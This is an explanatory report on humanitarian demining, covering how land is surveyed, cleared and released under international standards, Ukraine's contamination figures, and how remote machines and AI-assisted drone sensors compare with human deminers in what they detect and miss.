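# Whether AI should replace human deminers

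## How mined land is cleared and declared safe

Humanitarian demining means finding and removing the explosive weapons that a war leaves behind, so that civilians can use the land again. It is one part of mine action, which also includes warning people about the danger and helping survivors. Besides landmines, the weapons include unexploded shells, unexploded bomblets scattered by cluster munitions, abandoned ammunition, booby traps, and devices built by armed groups. Practitioners call all of these explosive ordnance.

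Such weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The figure comes from the latest Landmine Monitor, the annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The true number is probably higher because some cases go unrecorded, the campaign's experts say in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr*. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the recorded casualties, and half of the civilians whose age is known were children, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891. In Syria the number rose by more than half, to 1,602, which a Monitor co-author attributes to people going home after the war in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).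 The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that countries declared less land safe in 2025 than the year before.

The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), on which affected countries base their own standards. In each country a national mine action authority, often a committee of several ministries, regulates the work, accredits the organisations that do it and sets the criteria for releasing land. The central international standard, *Land Release* (2009, fifth amendment February 2019), defines land release as applying "all reasonable effort" to identify, define and remove both the presence and the suspicion of explosive ordnance. Suspicion matters because most of the work, measured by area, consists of showing that land contains no explosive ordnance.

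### From a rumour to a boundary

A hypothetical ten-hectare field lies beside a village that soldiers held for a month. An earlier team listed the whole field as dangerous on the national register, and nobody has ploughed it since.

Work starts with a non-technical survey, which uses no clearance tools. Surveyors interview farmers, passing herders and, if they can find them, soldiers who fought there. They collect accident reports and military records, and study aerial pictures, which some operators now scan with AI models. Then they decide which parts of the field to put on the register and under which label.

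UNMAS classifies a hazardous area as suspected or confirmed according to the kind of evidence. A suspected hazardous area rests on indirect evidence, such as a villager's report, a military record of doubtful reliability, past fighting there, or productive land that nobody uses. A confirmed hazardous area needs direct evidence, such as visible pieces of ordnance, craters, old minefield fencing, or an explosion set off by an animal or a grass fire. An accident counts as direct evidence if surveyors can establish exactly where it happened, and as indirect evidence otherwise. Accidents can also prompt clearance. Near the Ukrainian village of Myrotske, the HALO Trust, a large demining charity, began work after a serviceman stepped on an anti-personnel mine while collecting firewood, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of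 mines*.

Fear alone is not enough to record land as suspected of being mined. This distinction is hard to draw, because unused farmland counts as indirect evidence, and fear is often why it is unused. UNMAS also warns against recording land as suspected merely because surveyors cannot reach it or know little about it.

Suppose the surveyors learn that the soldiers dug in along the northern edge, and that herders have driven cattle across the southern six hectares for two summers without an accident. They conclude that there is no evidence of contamination in those six hectares and take them off the register. Land taken off the register this way, without anyone searching it with a detector, is called cancelled land.

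The other four hectares go to technical survey. This time a team enters the ground, with metal detectors, dogs or machines, but searches only part of it, in lanes placed where a row of mines would have to cross them. The team finds two mines close to the old trench and nothing in the lanes farther out, so it releases three hectares as reduced land. The remaining hectare needs clearance, which is a full search, before it becomes cleared land.

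The proportions are invented but plausible. *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), from Mine Action Review, a research project that follows clearance country by country, gives figures for land in Ukraine registered as possibly containing cluster munition remnants. In 2025 survey teams cancelled 98.39 square kilometres of it and reduced another 10.96. Clearance accounted for 4.19, or under 4 per cent of the total. Ukraine's own database put the cleared area at 41.4 square kilometres, but 38.4 of those turned out to hold no cluster munition remnants, so Mine Action Review used the lower total that international charities reported. Deminers spent a good deal of labour on land that held no cluster munition remnants, though it may have held other ordnance.

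The order of the steps can vary. UNMAS lets a team go straight to clearance where the evidence justifies it, though not as a default, and the boundary can change again depending on what the team finds during clearance.

### In the lane

The Straits Times describes a dozen deminers at Myrotske advancing in rows and sweeping their metal detectors in unison. In woods near a second site, north of Kyiv, a deminer in a protective vest and visor crouches to search for a possible mine by hand. Procedures differ between organisations, but a typical one runs as follows.

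Each deminer works in a lane about a metre wide, with marked edges and a stick lying across the front to show where safe ground ends. Before using the detector, the deminer looks over the next half metre or so, feels for tripwires and cuts back the vegetation in thin layers. The deminer then sweeps the detector head slowly from side to side, close to the soil, overlapping each pass with the one before and going a little past the edges of the lane. The deminer has already tested the detector on a sample target that day, because a detector that has drifted out of tune can pass over a mine without sounding.

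If the detector sounds, the deminer approaches the spot from several directions to locate the centre of the signal and puts a marker there. The deminer starts digging or prodding short of the marker and works towards it at a shallow angle, so that the tool meets the side of a mine and not the pressure plate on top. The object is usually a nail, a bottle cap or a shell fragment. The deminer removes it and sweeps the spot again, since a second object can lie under the first.

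If the object is a mine, the deminer exposes just enough of it to recognise what it is, marks it, stops and calls a supervisor. The supervisor identifies the type and the state of the fuze and decides how to destroy it. The usual method is to detonate a small explosive charge beside the mine, with everyone at a safe distance. If a blast there would wreck a house or a pipeline, a specialist may disarm the mine or move it. In Ukraine, several international organisations were still waiting in 2024 for accreditation to dispose of ordnance, for which they first needed permission to use, transport and store explosives, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). Once the mine is gone, the deminer checks the hole, moves the stick forward and begins again.

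Clearance is slow partly because metal detectors pick up any metal, and former battlefields are full of it. Paul Heslop, the UN's senior mine action adviser in Ukraine and an advocate of new technology there, notes in *Ukraine Is Changing the Future of Mine Action* (2026) that deminers often have to investigate every signal by hand, which takes time and puts lives at risk.

### What "cleared" means

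Land is cleared when a team has removed or destroyed all the *specified* hazards within a defined area, to a *specified* depth. If a team searched a field for anti-personnel mines near the surface, a large bomb three metres down does not make the clearance defective. UNMAS says that an authority may release land from suspicion of mines or bomblets even while other ordnance is still suspected there.

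The national authority sets the search requirements. UNMAS's *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory technical note, not a standard, asks each country to fix a minimum clearance depth and a minimum target size, the smallest object the search must find. Searching deeper or for smaller objects produces more signals and requires more digging, so deminers clear fewer square metres a day.

Near the front, Ukraine's state services carry out a rapid response that clears only the surface, and the government warns that this does not guarantee full clearance. Mine Action Review expects that much of that ground will need another survey later. But it also asks Ukraine to review how deep teams must search when the hazard lies on the surface.

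A change in national criteria can change how much land is released, even when the ground is the same. In 2024 Ukraine's rules allowed cancellation only for certain tasks with no history of mines or cluster munitions, and international operators called the instructions too restrictive. Survey teams cancelled 7.01 square kilometres that year. In 2025 the authorities adapted the guidelines and accepted cancellation more readily, and the area cancelled for cluster munitions alone was fourteen times the 2024 total for all ordnance.

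### When finding nothing counts

Deminers spend most of their day without finding a mine, and most survey lanes end without a find. Whether finding nothing is evidence that the land is clear depends on the search method. Under the UNMAS criterion for releasing land, a team that found no evidence of contamination has to show that its efforts "could reasonably have been expected to find evidence" had there been any. A team that did find contamination has to show that its efforts could be expected to find and remove all of it, within the specified limits.

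How much an empty search lowers the chance that a mine is present depends on the method's detection rate. If *p* is the chance, before the search, that a strip of ground contains a mine, and *d* is the detection rate for that kind of mine in that kind of soil, then the chance that a mine is there after a search finds nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If the survey left a one-in-ten chance, an empty search lowers it to about 0.1 per cent with a method that finds 99 of every 100 such mines, but only to about 5 per cent with a method that finds half of them. If the mine has a plastic case and so little metal that the detector cannot register it at that depth, *d* is zero and the chance is still one in ten, however carefully the deminer worked.

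UNMAS does not require this calculation. It asks for a "sufficiently high level" of confidence without setting a percentage. But the same logic explains some of its demands. For instance, organisations must record and analyse how each tool performs against each type of hazard, because a detection rate for large metal-cased anti-vehicle mines is no help in a field that may hold small plastic ones.

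An interview that turns up no reports of mines, like a detector search that finds none, is good evidence only if it would probably have revealed any that were there. It is worth much less if the people who saw the fighting have fled, and some operators in Ukraine expect to survey areas again for this reason, according to Mine Action Review. According to the 2021 UNMAS note, surveyors can also miss contamination by not speaking to women, children or marginalised groups, who may know about it. Cancelled and reduced land requires the same level of confidence as cleared land, so weak interviews are not acceptable even where no one had planned to search the ground.

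### Enough effort, and the risk that remains

No search is perfect, and a team could always search again or dig deeper. The standards therefore use "all reasonable effort" as the rule for when to stop. UNMAS defines it as the minimum acceptable effort to find and record contaminated areas, or to rid land of ordnance and the suspicion of it. A team has made all reasonable effort when committing more resources would be unreasonable in relation to the expected results.

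"Reasonable" effort has to pass two tests. The first compares the cost of more work with its likely yield. The second requires that the search was capable of finding what might be there. A cheap method that cannot find the mines in question fails the second test, even if the next method up is very expensive. "Reasonable" still leaves a lot of room for judgment, and UNMAS leaves that judgment to the national authority, which has to define how much effort an investigation needs, how to weigh each kind of survey information, and how much reliable information must support a conclusion. The technical note also states that none of this changes a state's obligations under the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

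Residual risk is the risk that remains after all reasonable effort. The term doesn't specify how much risk remains, so two fields can both have "only residual risk" and differ greatly in danger. The ordnance that causes it is called residual contamination, and the UNMAS note attributes it to incomplete information, items that the equipment could not detect, landslides that move ordnance, and negligence or human error. An authority can estimate the risk only after releasing the land, by tracking accidents and missed items there over the years. It also has to keep a permanent service, often in the police or emergency services, that can respond when someone finds a shell. Under the note, a country with no plan for such a service has not applied all reasonable effort, however thorough its clearance was.

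### Records, inspection and handover

Declaring land safe is a claim about the effort made to clear it, so others must be able to check that effort later. At a minimum, UNMAS wants organisations to record what they found and did, where and when. For each item of ordnance, they record the type, depth, position and condition. The national authority keeps a record of the equipment and teams that worked on each piece of land. These records support the decision to release the land and any inspection of it. If a mine turns up years later, investigators use them to find out whether the team departed from the agreed process or the process itself was at fault.

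Quality management has two parts, quality assurance and quality control. For quality assurance, the authority accredits the organisation before work starts, then sends monitors during the work to see whether its people are competent and follow approved procedures. For quality control, an inspector may search a sample of the cleared land with a detector or check the survey file against the map. UNMAS does not insist on a second search, saying that formal inspections after clearance "may not always be necessary or justified", and it puts more weight on long-term monitoring. Confidence that the land is safe therefore depends largely on who cleared it and how, and only partly on a second search.

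In the imaginary village, the organisation hands over the field with its maps and records. UNMAS wants local men and women involved well before this point, because farmers who do not trust the result will not use the land. By accepting the handover, the national authority accepts on the government's behalf that the remaining risk is tolerably low. National policy determines who is liable if that proves wrong. Someone should return later to check whether people are farming the field and whether any ordnance has surfaced. If direct evidence of ordnance appears on the six cancelled hectares, they go back on the register as a confirmed hazardous area.

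### How much of Ukraine is contaminated

Ukraine's best-known figure fits none of these categories. In February 2026 the state platform Demine Ukraine listed 132,076 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country, as "at risk of contamination", in the words of a text on ReliefWeb. The Straits Times rounds the figure and describes the land as still contaminated by mines. Officials also mix the two descriptions. Media Center Ukraine (2025) quotes a State Emergency Service official who called 136,000 square kilometres "contaminated", then explained that the figure included occupied land and the front line, and that teams could work on only about 30,000 square kilometres of it.

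In 2023 the Defence Ministry counted about 174,000 square kilometres, including sea areas, as potentially contaminated, based on where fighting had taken place or was continuing, according to Ukrinform's *In Ukraine, 174,000 km2 potentially polluted by explosive objects*. Ukrinform's *Some 156K sq km in Ukraine potentially mine-contaminated* reports that about 18,000 square kilometres were removed from the total by the end of that year because non-technical survey found no evidence of contamination there. The platform lists 41,924 square kilometres as returned to use by February 2026, which, added to the current figure of 132,076, makes exactly 174,000. The current figure therefore appears to be the 2023 estimate minus the land released since, rather than a new measurement.

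The area registered as hazardous is tiny by comparison. Mine Action Review found that at the end of 2024, Ukraine had 105,877 square kilometres under its control awaiting a first survey, while surveyors had recorded only 76.72 square kilometres as suspected or confirmed to hold anti-personnel mines. A year later, the area that might hold cluster munition remnants was 539.51 square kilometres. These registered areas will grow as surveys proceed, but nobody expects them to approach the national figure.

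Sources disagree on how far they will grow. Global Issues' *'It is an elephant'* (2025) reports Heslop's remark that for every contaminated square kilometre there are 100 that are not. Norwegian People's Aid, a large demining charity, classed less than 5 per cent of the land it surveyed as suspected or confirmed to be hazardous. Officials cited in UNITED24 Media's *Nearly one quarter of Ukraine is covered in mines* expect 20 to 30 per cent of the potentially contaminated land to need direct demining. Part of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, since land can need a search and turn out to contain no explosives. The low shares also come from the quieter parts of the country, because non-governmental teams are not allowed to work within 20 kilometres of the front or the state border. Mine Action Review places the vast majority of the contamination inside the front line, a strip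 about 1,200 kilometres long and 5 kilometres deep. This strip covers some 6,000 square kilometres, under 5 per cent of the national figure.

The size of the job depends greatly on which reading one adopts. Ukraine's military demined 1,347 hectares in September 2026, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (2026). At that rate, 132,000 square kilometres would take about 800 years, yet almost 42,000 square kilometres came off the total in roughly three years, a good part of it through survey. Progress reports further blur the difference between survey and clearance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Three times Kyiv's area* (2026) reports that one military service "surveyed and cleared" more than 230,000 hectares, without giving separate figures for each.

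Ukraine plans to finish a first survey of all accessible land by the end of 2026 and had surveyed 65 per cent of it by late May. According to Mine Action Review, no reliable estimate yet exists for either mines or cluster munitions.

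## What replacing a deminer could mean

Whether a machine can replace a deminer depends on which part of the job is meant. A drone that photographs a field saves a surveyor a dangerous walk, and a remote-controlled digger saves a deminer a long time kneeling with a trowel, but neither does the whole job.

### The tasks inside the job

In the lane, a deminer searches, locates, identifies and destroys, a sequence that *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) describes as traditional. People also choose where to search, dig before a buried object can be identified, and decide at the end that the land is safe. Including these steps is useful when considering automation, because a machine can take over any of the tasks while people keep the rest.

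Choosing where to search is a natural task for software because it involves no contact with the ground. At the HALO Trust, AI scans aerial imagery for likely contamination and ground teams then narrow down the search zones with sensors, according to Geo Week News' *How Drones and AI Are Helping Clear 36,000 Landmines in Ukraine*. Mapping software lays the danger zones over schools and hospitals to show which areas to clear first. In de Bray's *Deminers race to keep up with military technology*, Heslop, the UN adviser, suggests that AI and advanced scanning could shrink a search from a football pitch to the goalkeeper's six-yard box. He meant this as an illustration, but the six-yard box is under 2 per cent of a pitch. If nobody searches the rest, the software has in effect also helped to decide that it is safe.

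Detecting means picking up a sign of an object, and confirming means establishing what the object is. The HALO Trust's *In Ukraine, technology is making demining faster and safer* (2025) describes how a HALO pilot flies a small drone a few feet above the ground, photographs suspicious items and marks their coordinates for the clearance team. This works for objects a camera can see. Ukraine has many of them because artillery, rockets, helicopters and drones lay most of the mines there and, as Heslop points out, many never go below the surface. Identifying a buried object takes a sensor close to the soil and usually some digging.

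Deminers already detonate mines from a safe distance, after someone has placed the charge. Heslop says that drones and robots can now place a small charge or a flare instead.

Deciding that land is safe is a different kind of task. A single sensor reading isn't enough, because the decision covers the whole area, including the places where nobody found anything, and depends on the records of every earlier step.

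Some machines rearrange deminers' tasks instead of taking over one of them. According to LB.ua (2025), HALO's Robocat cuts vegetation and pulls out tripwires. Deminers used to look for these wires with probes, a slow and dangerous method that HALO has dropped. In one forest, Robocat removed several grenades and a signal mine, which fires flares when its wire breaks. The mine set part of the forest alight. Robocat then cut six-metre-wide lanes between 25-metre sectors, and deminers followed to do the manual search, which the machine had made safer.

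### Remote and autonomous operation

In remote operation, a person controls the machine from a distance and makes the decisions, whereas an autonomous machine decides for itself where to search, what it has found or what to do next. News reports often call both "robots" or "AI" without distinguishing them.

The excavator that Reuters described in April 2026 is operated remotely. Its driver, Oleksandr Liatsevych, sits in a portable steel cage with reinforced windows, wears virtual reality glasses and steers with a joystick, according to The Straits Times. The digger scoops up earth that may contain ordnance, and a grinder breaks it up. Because the machine processes all the soil, nobody has to detect and identify each item first, but a great deal of harmless earth gets moved too. A later version of the Reuters story, republished in The Real Truth as *Man, Machine and AI Combine in Battle to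 Clear Ukraine of Mines And Shells*, places the machine near the town of Ivankiv, and places the firewood accident there too, instead of in Myrotske. HALO's team at Ivankiv has cleared 13,000 square metres and found 18 mines and two hand grenades, according to Norad's *Clearing the way for agriculture and safe land*, or one item for every 650 square metres.

Liatsevych decides where the bucket goes and when to stop. He is only a few metres away, which is presumably why there is a cage. So a "remote" operator can still be in danger and still make the decisions.

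AI can also replace a deminer's judgment while leaving the deminer exposed to mines. For example, a deminer might walk across a strip of ground because an AI model marked it as clear. A single operation can combine both kinds of replacement, as when a pilot steers a drone by hand while software labels the mines in its pictures.

Distance affects how well people work, even when they still make every decision. Liatsevych says driving with a joystick is very different from driving in a cab, and that he found it hard at first because he had played few computer games as a child.

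Ukraine's state standard on mechanised demining, in force since 1 May 2025, sets requirements for training and certifying operators and covers safety under "remote and autonomous control", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine officially introduces the specialty of UAV operators*. But even if a self-steering machine met every safety rule, the national authority could still give no weight to its finding that a field was free of mines when deciding whether to release the land.

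### What "keep a person on the ground" can mean

Someone who wants to keep a person on the ground may mean that a person must search the soil, that a person must check the machine's result, or that a person must take responsibility for releasing the land. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

Nobody can search the soil from a distance if searching means what the deminer in the lane does. A looser definition would include an operator who steers a robot carrying a detector and listens to the signals. The operator then supplies judgment but not eyes and hands close to the ground, and those may be what the person making the claim values.

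A person working from a distance can check a machine's alarm more fully than its report that the ground is empty. An alarm gives the person an object or a signal to examine. They can study the photograph, send a robot with a camera, or expose the object with a remote digger and look again. A report of empty ground may leave nothing to look at. A reviewer of the same images can catch a mine that the software overlooked, but not one that never showed up in them. Checking the ground itself takes a follow-on search, preferably by a method with different weaknesses. A person could send a second machine to do that and read its results from a safe place. Whether this is as good as sending a deminer depends on what each would find.

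A person can take responsibility for releasing land without being in the field. National officials already accept land based on maps, records and inspections, without sweeping it themselves. They could accept a machine's records in the same way if those showed where the machine went, which ordnance it can find and which it tends to miss. Officials would need to be able to judge these records, because otherwise they would be responsible only nominally.

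A country could stop sending people to search the soil but still have people check the results and take responsibility for releasing the land. It could also keep deminers in the clearance lanes but have nobody check the AI-generated map used to decide where they search.

### Digging with compressed air

In a field in the Kharkiv region, Olena Kabanova, a 58-year-old HALO deminer, kneels and digs a rectangular pit around the spot where a detector has sounded. A dig like this can take 45 minutes. The DMR-7, a machine HALO is testing, can do it in about five, according to Digi24, a Romanian outlet relaying an October 2026 report in The Guardian. The machine looks like a small tank with a hose. An operator drives it into position from a safe place, and it blows the soil away with compressed air.

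The DMR-7 only excavates, so someone must already have found the spot. According to the Government of Japan's *Safer Demining Through Technology* (2025), its Japanese maker, IOS, first tried a drill, which did too little to reduce the risk of setting off the mine, and then found that compressed air removes soil without pressing on the switch. Once the mine is exposed and someone has worked out where its switch is, a person can lift it out by hand. Under this procedure, a person still goes to the hole, but after the most delicate digging is done.

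Clearing a field speeds up by less than the ninefold gain in digging, because digging is one task among several. In field trials in Cambodia from 2022 to October 2024, adding one of these machines to a clearance team raised the team's overall performance by 20 per cent. The ninefold figure comes from Ukraine, where the soil, procedures and probably the model of the machine were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a rough calculation shows how both could be true. If digging takes a share *f* of a team's time and becomes nine times faster, the whole job takes 1 − 8*f*/9 of its previous time. A 20 per cent gain in output then corresponds to an *f* of about 19 per cent. Even if digging filled half of the team's day, the machine would raise output by only 80 per cent.

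Kentaro Imai, who runs IOS, thinks that if better detection technologies become standard, compressed air could do the excavation that follows detection and so help to automate demining.

### A robot that goes in first

The Sapper's Assistant is a robot light enough to carry on foot that enters a hazardous area ahead of the deminer, or sapper. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches production of Sapper's Assistant first individual robotic demining system*, it surveys the ground and identifies possible threats, and the deminer decides from a distance what to do. The same chassis can carry cameras, sensors, a robotic arm, a device for neutralising explosives or a module for hauling away remnants. With the right attachments, it could therefore do the physical work of detecting, confirming and destroying explosives.

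Maksym Tkachenko, board chairman of Ukraine's Demining Cluster, which developed the robot, says that it reduces the danger to human deminers but does not replace them. On this account, the robot enters first and a person still makes the decisions. Tkachenko was announcing production of the first 100 units, so his account describes the division of labour the developers intend and is not evidence of how well the robot performs on mined ground. He also wants the robots to work in teams, with one scouting, another neutralising ordnance and a third carrying it off. A deminer supervising three machines at once will probably have to leave some of the smaller decisions to them, which will make the line between remote and autonomous operation harder to draw.

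### Mines that nobody can walk up to

Good remote decisions depend on good information, and newer mines make that information harder to get. The Russian POM-3 comes down on a small parachute and settles on splayed, spring-loaded feet. Prospect's *Careful where you tread* (2025) explains that its seismic sensor picks up footsteps, so it needs no tripwire. It weighs little more than a kilogram, and people can mistake it for a discarded thermos flask.

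Anda Riza, a HALO unit commander, says in Digi24 that her teams completely avoid some villages because of such mines. If a person must search the soil there, for now nobody searches it and the mines stay in place.

Machines can partly avoid this problem. A drone can photograph a POM-3 standing on the surface without shaking the ground, and a drone or robot could then destroy it where it stands. If a ground robot sets one off by accident, the loss is a robot rather than a person. Confirming that a device is harmless remains difficult. Deminers used to move a suspicious device from a distance before anyone touched it, reasoning that most booby traps went off when lifted or pulled. Hewitson and Timtchenko warn that this precaution no longer shows that a device is safe. Newer fuzes can react to proximity, magnetic fields, disturbance or a combination of these, and some go off only after a programmed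 delay. Checking a device's state may require partly dismantling it, which can cause an explosion. According to Heslop, even a detector's magnetic field can set off some mines.

Blowing the device up in place avoids the question, but in a village the blast may wreck a house. Checking the machines' work on foot is also dangerous, because the deminer may set off a POM-3 that the machines missed.

Hewitson and Timtchenko write that humanitarian teams have not yet encountered many of the most dangerous combinations of munition and fuze, because most of these are in contested areas. Teams will encounter more of them if the front moves or the fighting stops.

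### The rule against driving from the cab

In Ukraine, health and safety standards often require demining crews to operate machines remotely rather than with a driver on board, according to Digi24. Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*, which draws on the same Guardian report, attributes the requirement to "some" safety rules. Riza says remote operation is much slower than having a person in the cab, and calls this her teams' biggest challenge.

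Riza's complaint is compatible with the HALO Trust's enthusiasm for remote machines because they make different comparisons. One of HALO's operators stands behind a metal shield and controls a skid steer, a compact loader, with a bucket that sifts metal out of the soil. HALO says this can raise a deminer's daily output from 1.9 square metres by hand to 200, though the fundraising page that gives the figure does not describe the ground. Riza compares driving a machine from a distance with driving it from inside, and does not quantify the difference.

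The restriction does not seem to be a general ban. The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Порядок реалізації експериментального проекту щодо здійснення обов’язкової сертифікації механізованих засобів розмінування* (2024), which made certification of demining machines compulsory, clearly provides for some of them to have drivers on board. A humanitarian machine must protect its operator when grenades, anti-personnel mines or a charge equivalent to at least 6 kilograms of TNT explode under any wheel or track or under the hull. Only military machines have to protect the operator against a TM-62, a common anti-tank mine. A certified humanitarian cab may therefore not protect its driver in a field with anti-tank mines, which would be a sensible reason to take the driver out. Remote-controlled machines are a separate class with their own requirements for the size of blast the chassis must survive.

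The rule that keeps drivers out of armoured cabs slows the work and saves no labour, since the driver still makes every decision. Yet the same sector sends other people on foot to search with detectors. There is some reason to treat the two jobs differently, because a digger does much the same work whether its driver sits inside or stands behind a shield, while it is far less clear that a sensor on a machine would find what a deminer would.

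## What automated detection finds and misses

Finding a mine from the air requires a sensor to register some trace of it and software or a person to recognise that trace. Better software improves only the recognition. A colour photograph will not show a mine under ten centimetres of soil, however well developers train the model that analyses it.

Some AI tools for mine action do not detect mines. RELand, which researchers developed with data from Colombia, uses an area's geography, population and record of past incidents to estimate how likely it is to contain mines. A survey team can use the estimate to choose where to look first. RELand uses no sensor readings of the ground, so it has no detection rate.

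### From flight to map

Norwegian People's Aid has used image-recognition software in its Ukrainian surveys since December 2023. The charity's own study, Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, describes the procedure. A pilot flies a drone over the area at a set height, and the camera takes overlapping photographs, each with its coordinates. Software stitches them into an orthomosaic, a single flat image that lines up with a map.

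An orthomosaic is too large for a recognition model to process at once. Most of the models that Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested in *SULAND_v2* take images of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a whole field to that size would erase the mines, so developers usually cut the image into tiles and run the model on each one. The tiles overlap so that a mine on the edge of one appears whole in another. If each pixel covers half a centimetre of ground, a tile covers a square 3.2 metres on each side, and a hectare takes nearly a thousand tiles even without overlap.

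Developers train the model on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the mines. On a new tile, the model produces its own boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold finds more mines but raises more false alarms. A mine that scores just below the threshold isn't marked on the map, so its location looks the same as empty ground.

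Norwegian People's Aid uses SpotlightAI, a service from the company Safe Pro, to detect suspicious objects in images. The detections appear on a web page, where a reviewer marks each one as confirmed, suspect or removed. The results then go into mapping software, and surveyors use them to draw the boundary of the hazardous area. Before the charity had this software, its staff went through the whole image mosaic frame by frame and marked every suspicious object themselves. By October 2025 the charity had processed more than a million images with SpotlightAI and confirmed 17,625 items, about one for every 57 images.

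### What each sensor can register

A colour camera records reflected light, so plants as well as soil can hide a mine from it. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, Baur writes that vegetation may be the most important consideration in searching from the air. He developed a way to estimate, from a three-dimensional model of the surface, what share of the items in a patch an image model will find. A team could use this estimate to give less weight to an empty result in long grass than to one on bare earth. Multispectral and hyperspectral cameras split light into more bands than an ordinary camera, which can help to distinguish green plastic from green leaves, but they also need a clear view of the object.

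A thermal camera detects the heat a surface gives off. Mines warm and cool at a different rate from soil, so they stand out best while the temperature is changing and can disappear when mine and soil are equally warm. A mine just below the surface sometimes shows as a faint warm or cool patch. Artificially heating the ground strengthens the contrast, but *UAV-based detection of landmines using infrared thermography* (2024) points out that the heat could also set off the mine.

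Magnetometers measure the small distortions that iron and steel, but not plastic or aluminium, cause in the Earth's magnetic field. A metal detector sends out a changing magnetic field, which creates electric currents in any nearby metal, and picks up the weak field those currents produce. Both signals fade quickly with distance, so both instruments have to stay close to the ground.

Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes from places where the material changes. It can register a plastic mine, but stones, roots and animal burrows produce echoes too. Performance also depends heavily on soil type. Wet clay, for example, absorbs much of the signal.

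Some sensors detect the explosive itself, so in principle a nail or a bottle cap does not trigger them. In nuclear quadrupole resonance, a radio pulse makes nitrogen nuclei in the explosive give off a faint signal at a characteristic frequency. The signal from TNT is very weak, and a metal case blocks it. Others sample the air or soil for molecules that have leaked out of the mine. These traces are also faint and can drift away from the mine.

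### Small mines from higher up

Even when a mine lies in full view, detection depends heavily on its size and the height of the flight. For *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká filmed 21 types of inert mine on the surface in Leavenworth, Kansas, with a colour camera and a thermal camera. They flew in January and May, after sunrise, at noon and before sunset. They later blended the colour and thermal pictures in different proportions, and blends that were 10 to 30 per cent thermal worked best. Gallagher and Oughton released the pictures as a public dataset, *AMLID* (2025).

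The study scores its models by mean average precision, which combines misses and false alarms across all confidence thresholds. A detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps the true one closely enough. The scores can be compared within the study, but they are not the percentage of mines found. The score was 61.9 per cent for anti-tank mines and 19.2 per cent for anti-personnel mines, which are several times smaller. For plastic anti-personnel mines, it was 44.7 per cent from a height of 5 metres and 7.1 per cent from 20 metres.

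Camera resolution explains part of this drop. The thermal camera had 336 pixels across a 45-degree view, so each pixel covered about 1.2 centimetres of ground from 5 metres up and about 5 centimetres from 20. A mine ten centimetres wide would span about eight pixels at the lower height and two at the higher. Flying lower gives a more detailed picture but covers a narrower strip, so the survey takes longer.

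The average score also varied with season and time of day, from 29.3 per cent at noon in May to 50.8 per cent on January afternoons. The headline result, 86.8 per cent for the best model, is hard to reconcile with that model's scores by mine type. It averaged 70.3 per cent for plastic anti-tank mines and less for every other kind, so 86.8 per cent cannot be an average of those scores.

### A test field in Oklahoma

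For a broad comparison of sensors, Baur and his colleagues planted 143 disarmed devices in a ploughed field in Oklahoma covering less than an acre, Columbia University reports. These included landmines, submunitions, unexploded shells and improvised devices. Some lay on the surface, while others were half-buried or fully buried, according to *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection* (2025). The researchers recorded every item's position, information nobody has for a real minefield, so they could tell exactly what each sensor missed.

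The Demining Research Community, a non-profit, reports that its own team and teams from five universities and two companies tested their equipment at the site between June 2023 and June 2024. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (Baur, Lekhak and colleagues, 2026) compares the 34 resulting datasets. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

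Colour photographs had the highest detection rate on the surface, at 94.8 per cent. That rate is for the type of imagery, not a particular AI model. Only 45.4 per cent of the targets were distinctive enough to be uniquely identifiable. The others could presumably be mistaken for something else, which means more false alarms or more work for whoever checks the pictures.

Handheld metal detectors and magnetometers found more than 95 per cent of the buried items containing iron or steel, but under 10 per cent of the plastic ones. Ground-penetrating radar found 55.6 per cent of buried plastic items from a cart, but 18.2 per cent from a drone flying only half a metre above the ground. The cart and the drone carried different radars over different plots, so height may not explain the whole difference.

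No single method did well on everything. Baur concludes in his thesis that the traditional handheld metal detector is still the most effective tool for finding buried items. This is true for the field as a whole, where many items contained metal, but not for plastic items.

### What a deminer with a metal detector misses

A metal detector is a deminer's main tool, so the handheld results give some idea of what manual search can miss. If a strip has a one-in-ten chance of holding a steel mine, and the detector finds 95 per cent of such mines, a sweep that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. For a plastic mine, with a detection rate of 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

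*AMLID* describes newer mines as mostly plastic and metal ones as increasingly rare, although some mines used in Ukraine, such as the TM-62M anti-tank mine, have metal cases.

The 10 per cent figure probably understates what a deminer can do. One of the handheld instruments on the Oklahoma field responds only to iron and steel. Another, the MineLab CTX 3030, responds to all metals, but the manufacturer sells it to treasure hunters. Many "plastic" mines contain a little metal, such as a firing pin or a detonator capsule, and manufacturers design demining detectors to find such small pieces near the surface. Inert mines may also lack some of the metal that a live fuze contains. How much better a deminer would do with the right equipment depends on the mine, its depth and the soil.

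The Oklahoma figures are also rates for instruments on a test field. The full procedure in the lane should catch some mines that an instrument alone would miss, but a deminer who has dug up nails for six hours may become careless. A fair comparison between people and machines would need the miss rate of working deminers, measured on the same kinds of mine in the same soil.

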